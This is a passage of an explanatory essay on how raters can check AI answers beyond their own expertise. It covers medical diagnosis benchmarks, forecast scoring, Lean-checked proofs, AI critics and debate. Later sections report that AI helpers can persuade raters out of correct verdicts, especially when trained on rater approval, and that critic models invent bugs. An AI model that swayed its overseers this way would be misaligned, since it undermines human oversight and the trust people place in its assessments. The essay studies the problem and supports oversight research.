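The physician's objections would still be somewhat informative, because people and models make different mistakes. Suppose the system is right in 83 of 100 cases and the physician in 36, including 4 that the system got wrong. A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would correct 4 errors and introduce 51. When a weaker expert objects, it therefore makes more sense to order another test than to mark the answer wrong.

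### Producing an answer and checking one

Real physicians might read a diagnosis they had never considered and see that it was right, since people can often check an answer they couldn't have produced.

In 1769, the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that nobody could make a fifth power by adding fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find an exception:

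27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

It took almost two centuries to find a counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in a few minutes that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ and 144⁵ both equal 61,917,364,224. Someone who can't write a program can still test one by running it, though Wen and colleagues' raters often ran too few tests to find the faults. A mathematician can also follow each step of a proof they would never have thought of.

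Reading helps much less with a diagnosis. The chatbot's answer about the pink bump is coherent and applies real warning signs correctly, and it would take a biopsy to show that the answer is wrong. For a forecast, the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet. An expert can catch a contradiction or a false statement in either kind of answer, but beyond that they can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and that judgment depends heavily on what they already believe. An expert with no better method has to solve the problem again, as GPT-4o did on *JudgeBench*.

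A rater needs a way to check an answer without already knowing it, and this matters more than the subject. Anyone can look up whether lisinopril raises potassium, but some proofs are too long for any mathematician to check by reading them.

### Known outcomes and new experiments

One way to check answers beyond a rater's own ability is to compare them with what actually happened, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer. The researcher collects cases whose outcome is known, hides the outcome from the model, records its answer, and counts the matches. The model must not have seen the outcomes in training, and in medical cases someone still has to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same disease.

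Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. To do this, it simulated a panel of doctors who proposed diagnoses and challenged each other's. Human physicians working without reference materials got 22% right, according to 박 (2026) in a Korean news site article, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

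The same report relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, while hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or whole teams. This weakens the comparison with doctors but doesn't affect the 83% score, which was measured against the established diagnoses. A more serious limit is that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft plans a hospital study to find out. Also, unlike many real cases, every case in the test had eventually been diagnosed.

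Forecasts can have known outcomes too, if one waits. A researcher can score each forecast with

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over many events is the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance and an expert gives it 60%. If the event happens, the model scores 0.01 and the expert 0.16. If it doesn't, the model scores 0.81 and the expert 0.36. Over many events that really do happen 90% of the time, the model will average 0.09 and the expert 0.18, but one event in ten will make the expert look better. A single outcome therefore says little about whose forecast deserved trust.

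When no outcome exists, researchers can sometimes create one by experiment. They write down what the answer predicts, choose an alternative for comparison, randomly assign people or samples to the two, and measure the result. The TIME trial used this method to test the claim about taking blood pressure drugs at bedtime. Such experiments can take a lot of work. For example, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 10% to 8%. A developer might do that for one important recommendation, but not for every answer a chatbot gives.

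### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Mathematicians can write a formal proof, which a computer checks down to the basic rules of logic. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof. He recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that it took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

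Both companies and mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean, then writes a proof in which every step must follow from the axioms or from theorems already proved. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, so the result doesn't depend on how confidently the proof is written or on the ability of the person reading it.

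On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, many of them with Lean proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles, a solution can satisfy 99% of the rules, while in others no solution satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture states that telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture more roughly, as the claim that meeting many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

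At first almost nobody understood the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained steps. In a quick vote among experts, the paper might well have lost to a clear, conventional proof with a hidden mistake, even though its own proof passed Lean's check.

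Lean can't check whether the theorem someone typed in is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a, b and c can all be 0, and the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. It is worse to add a condition that accidentally rules out every case, such as requiring whole numbers between 0 and 1, because the theorem is then trivially true and Lean will accept a proof that shows nothing.

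Checking the formal statement is usually far easier than checking the proof, but it still takes an expert. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, and some of the code proved an intermediate result instead, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

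Some statements are themselves too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a branch of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the true group would be missing from the list, and Lean should have rejected any proof that the list was complete.

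Experts also had to say what was new. Moshkovitz recognized that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture builds a strange recursive code unlike the ones researchers in the field had been using. A formal check could not have shown that the code was new, but Lean had already checked the proof, so Moshkovitz did not have to guess whether the idea worked. Reviewers had failed at that kind of guess when they assessed Si and colleagues' research proposals.

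The episode has changed what some mathematicians want from experts. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which covers proofs that nobody yet understands, among others, recommends that AI companies formalize such proofs where they can and pay for the work of understanding them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes giving academic credit to people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also states that authors remain responsible for their claims, even when a computer has checked them.

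### Why a reliable checker changes the economics

A developer can use an AI system that is often wrong if there is a reliable way to check its answers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to prove 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It solved 9, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The 344 failures used computing time but misled no one, because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

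Suppose the agent had instead written its proofs in ordinary prose, including a plausible but wrong proof for each of the 344, and an excellent referee had accepted 90% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. The referee would have accepted about 8 right proofs and 17 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the approved proofs would have been wrong.

An answer can also be too long for a rater to read in practice. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November 2026 to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to read it.

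The way Lean works is a better argument for formal checking than OpenAI's release, which offers only weak evidence of how much such checking matters in practice. The company soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But about 55% of the papers in the release had none, so three chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

### Splitting an answer into claims

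Outside mathematics, a rater can imitate formal checking by breaking an answer into small claims, checking each against a source, calculation or test, and then asking whether the conclusion follows. This replaces a question that is too hard for the rater with several they may be able to answer.

Checking an answer piece by piece works better on collections of facts, where a mistake affects only one item, than on chains of reasoning, where every step has to be right. A rater who judges each step correctly 99% of the time will judge every step of a 20-step argument correctly about 82% of the time, and every step of a 100-step argument correctly about 37% of the time. The proof checker Lean can handle millions of steps because its error rate per step is close to zero.

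An answer can also be wrong when every claim in it passes a check. A rater who checked each claim in the chatbot's answer about the pink bump would have approved it, because the answer left out the exception that mattered.

Sources help only if raters use them, and raters in studies by Wen and colleagues and by Miroyan and colleagues often lacked the time or inclination to do so. Showing the exact passage beside each claim probably helps more than attaching a long document. However, no source will contain a truly new claim.

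### AI critics

Since raters run out of time and attention, developers have tried giving them an AI system that looks for errors. In an early experiment at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The model caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that raters had marked "flawless", even though most of those examples did not involve code.

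The critic also described bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is the best argument for keeping a person involved, at least with models of that generation. People also preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but that result is harder to interpret because it is itself a preference rating, and a critique can sound thorough without being right.

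A critic is useful because it replaces the question "is anything wrong with this program?" with a more specific one, such as "does it crash when the list is empty?" Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and the critic flags 16 of these along with 20 of the 80 sound ones. A rater who investigates every flag examines 36 programs instead of 100 and can find most of the bugs. But a rater who believes the critic without checking will reject 20 sound programs and approve 4 faulty ones.

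In Hwang and colleagues' study, near-experts adopted an LLM judge's verdict more often than deep experts did, so the raters who most need help may also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

Moshkovitz had a better experience. Moshkovitz couldn't find a key part of the Unique Games argument set out in one place, and asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced it together from claims scattered across the paper. A mistake by Astra could have confused Moshkovitz about how the proof worked, but it couldn't have made a false theorem pass in Lean.

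### When the helper is persuasive

Most raters have no such protection, and an AI helper may persuade them without informing them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat debate champions at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such a system can presumably also talk a tired rater out of a correct verdict. Wen and colleagues' experiments with wrong answers suggest that the danger grows if developers train the helper on raters' approval.

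This evidence is indirect, because the systems were trying to persuade people to give to a charity, and that decision has no right answer that a donor could check. By contrast, a critic that points to line 40 of a program gives the rater something to test. The usual reply to the objection is therefore to require helpers to supply evidence that raters can check, such as a failing input or a quotation, and to ignore criticisms without it.

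Another reply is to have two AI helpers debate each other. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% with neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, presumably because it is easier to argue well for the truth. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. It is unclear whether debate would work as well without a source text to quote and check against, or when both models share a mistake and so neither points it out.

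A developer can also measure the helper's effect directly by having raters judge gold items with and without it. Average accuracy is not enough, because it can rise even when raters only copy the helper. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time alone, and the helper is right 80% of the time. Raters who always follow the helper will also be right 80% of the time, but they will accept all of its mistakes, and the developer could get the same accuracy from the helper alone without paying raters. The items the helper gets wrong are the informative ones, because raters add something if they still catch many of those mistakes.

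### Questions that none of these methods settles

Some outcomes arrive too late to help anyone choose a model. Someone choosing in 2026, for example, can't check a forecast about 2050. A good record on one-year forecasts is only modest evidence of accuracy on longer ones, since different things drive events over decades.

Some answers depend on outcomes that nobody will ever see. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not learn what the other would have done for that patient, and a trial shows only which works better on average. A government that adopts an AI system's economic plan can't see how the economy would have done without it. Historians face the same problem when they ask whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination in Sarajevo. Checking such an answer claim by claim can expose false dates and invented quotations, but its main conclusion still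 depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Judgments of importance are hard to check for a different reason. An insight may take decades to prove useful. The proof assistant Lean can verify that a theorem is correct, but not whether it will lead to a new field or a dead end.

Waiting for an outcome can't settle questions of value, such as how much risk a patient should accept for a longer life. Experts can describe the consequences of each choice, but knowing more about medicine doesn't make them, or a model, the right judge of which consequences matter most.

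When experts can't reliably judge an answer, a developer can still ask for their opinions and check the parts that can be checked. If the model has outperformed those experts wherever performance could be measured, their disapproval is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Their approval is weak evidence too, because they would also approve of a persuasive mistake.
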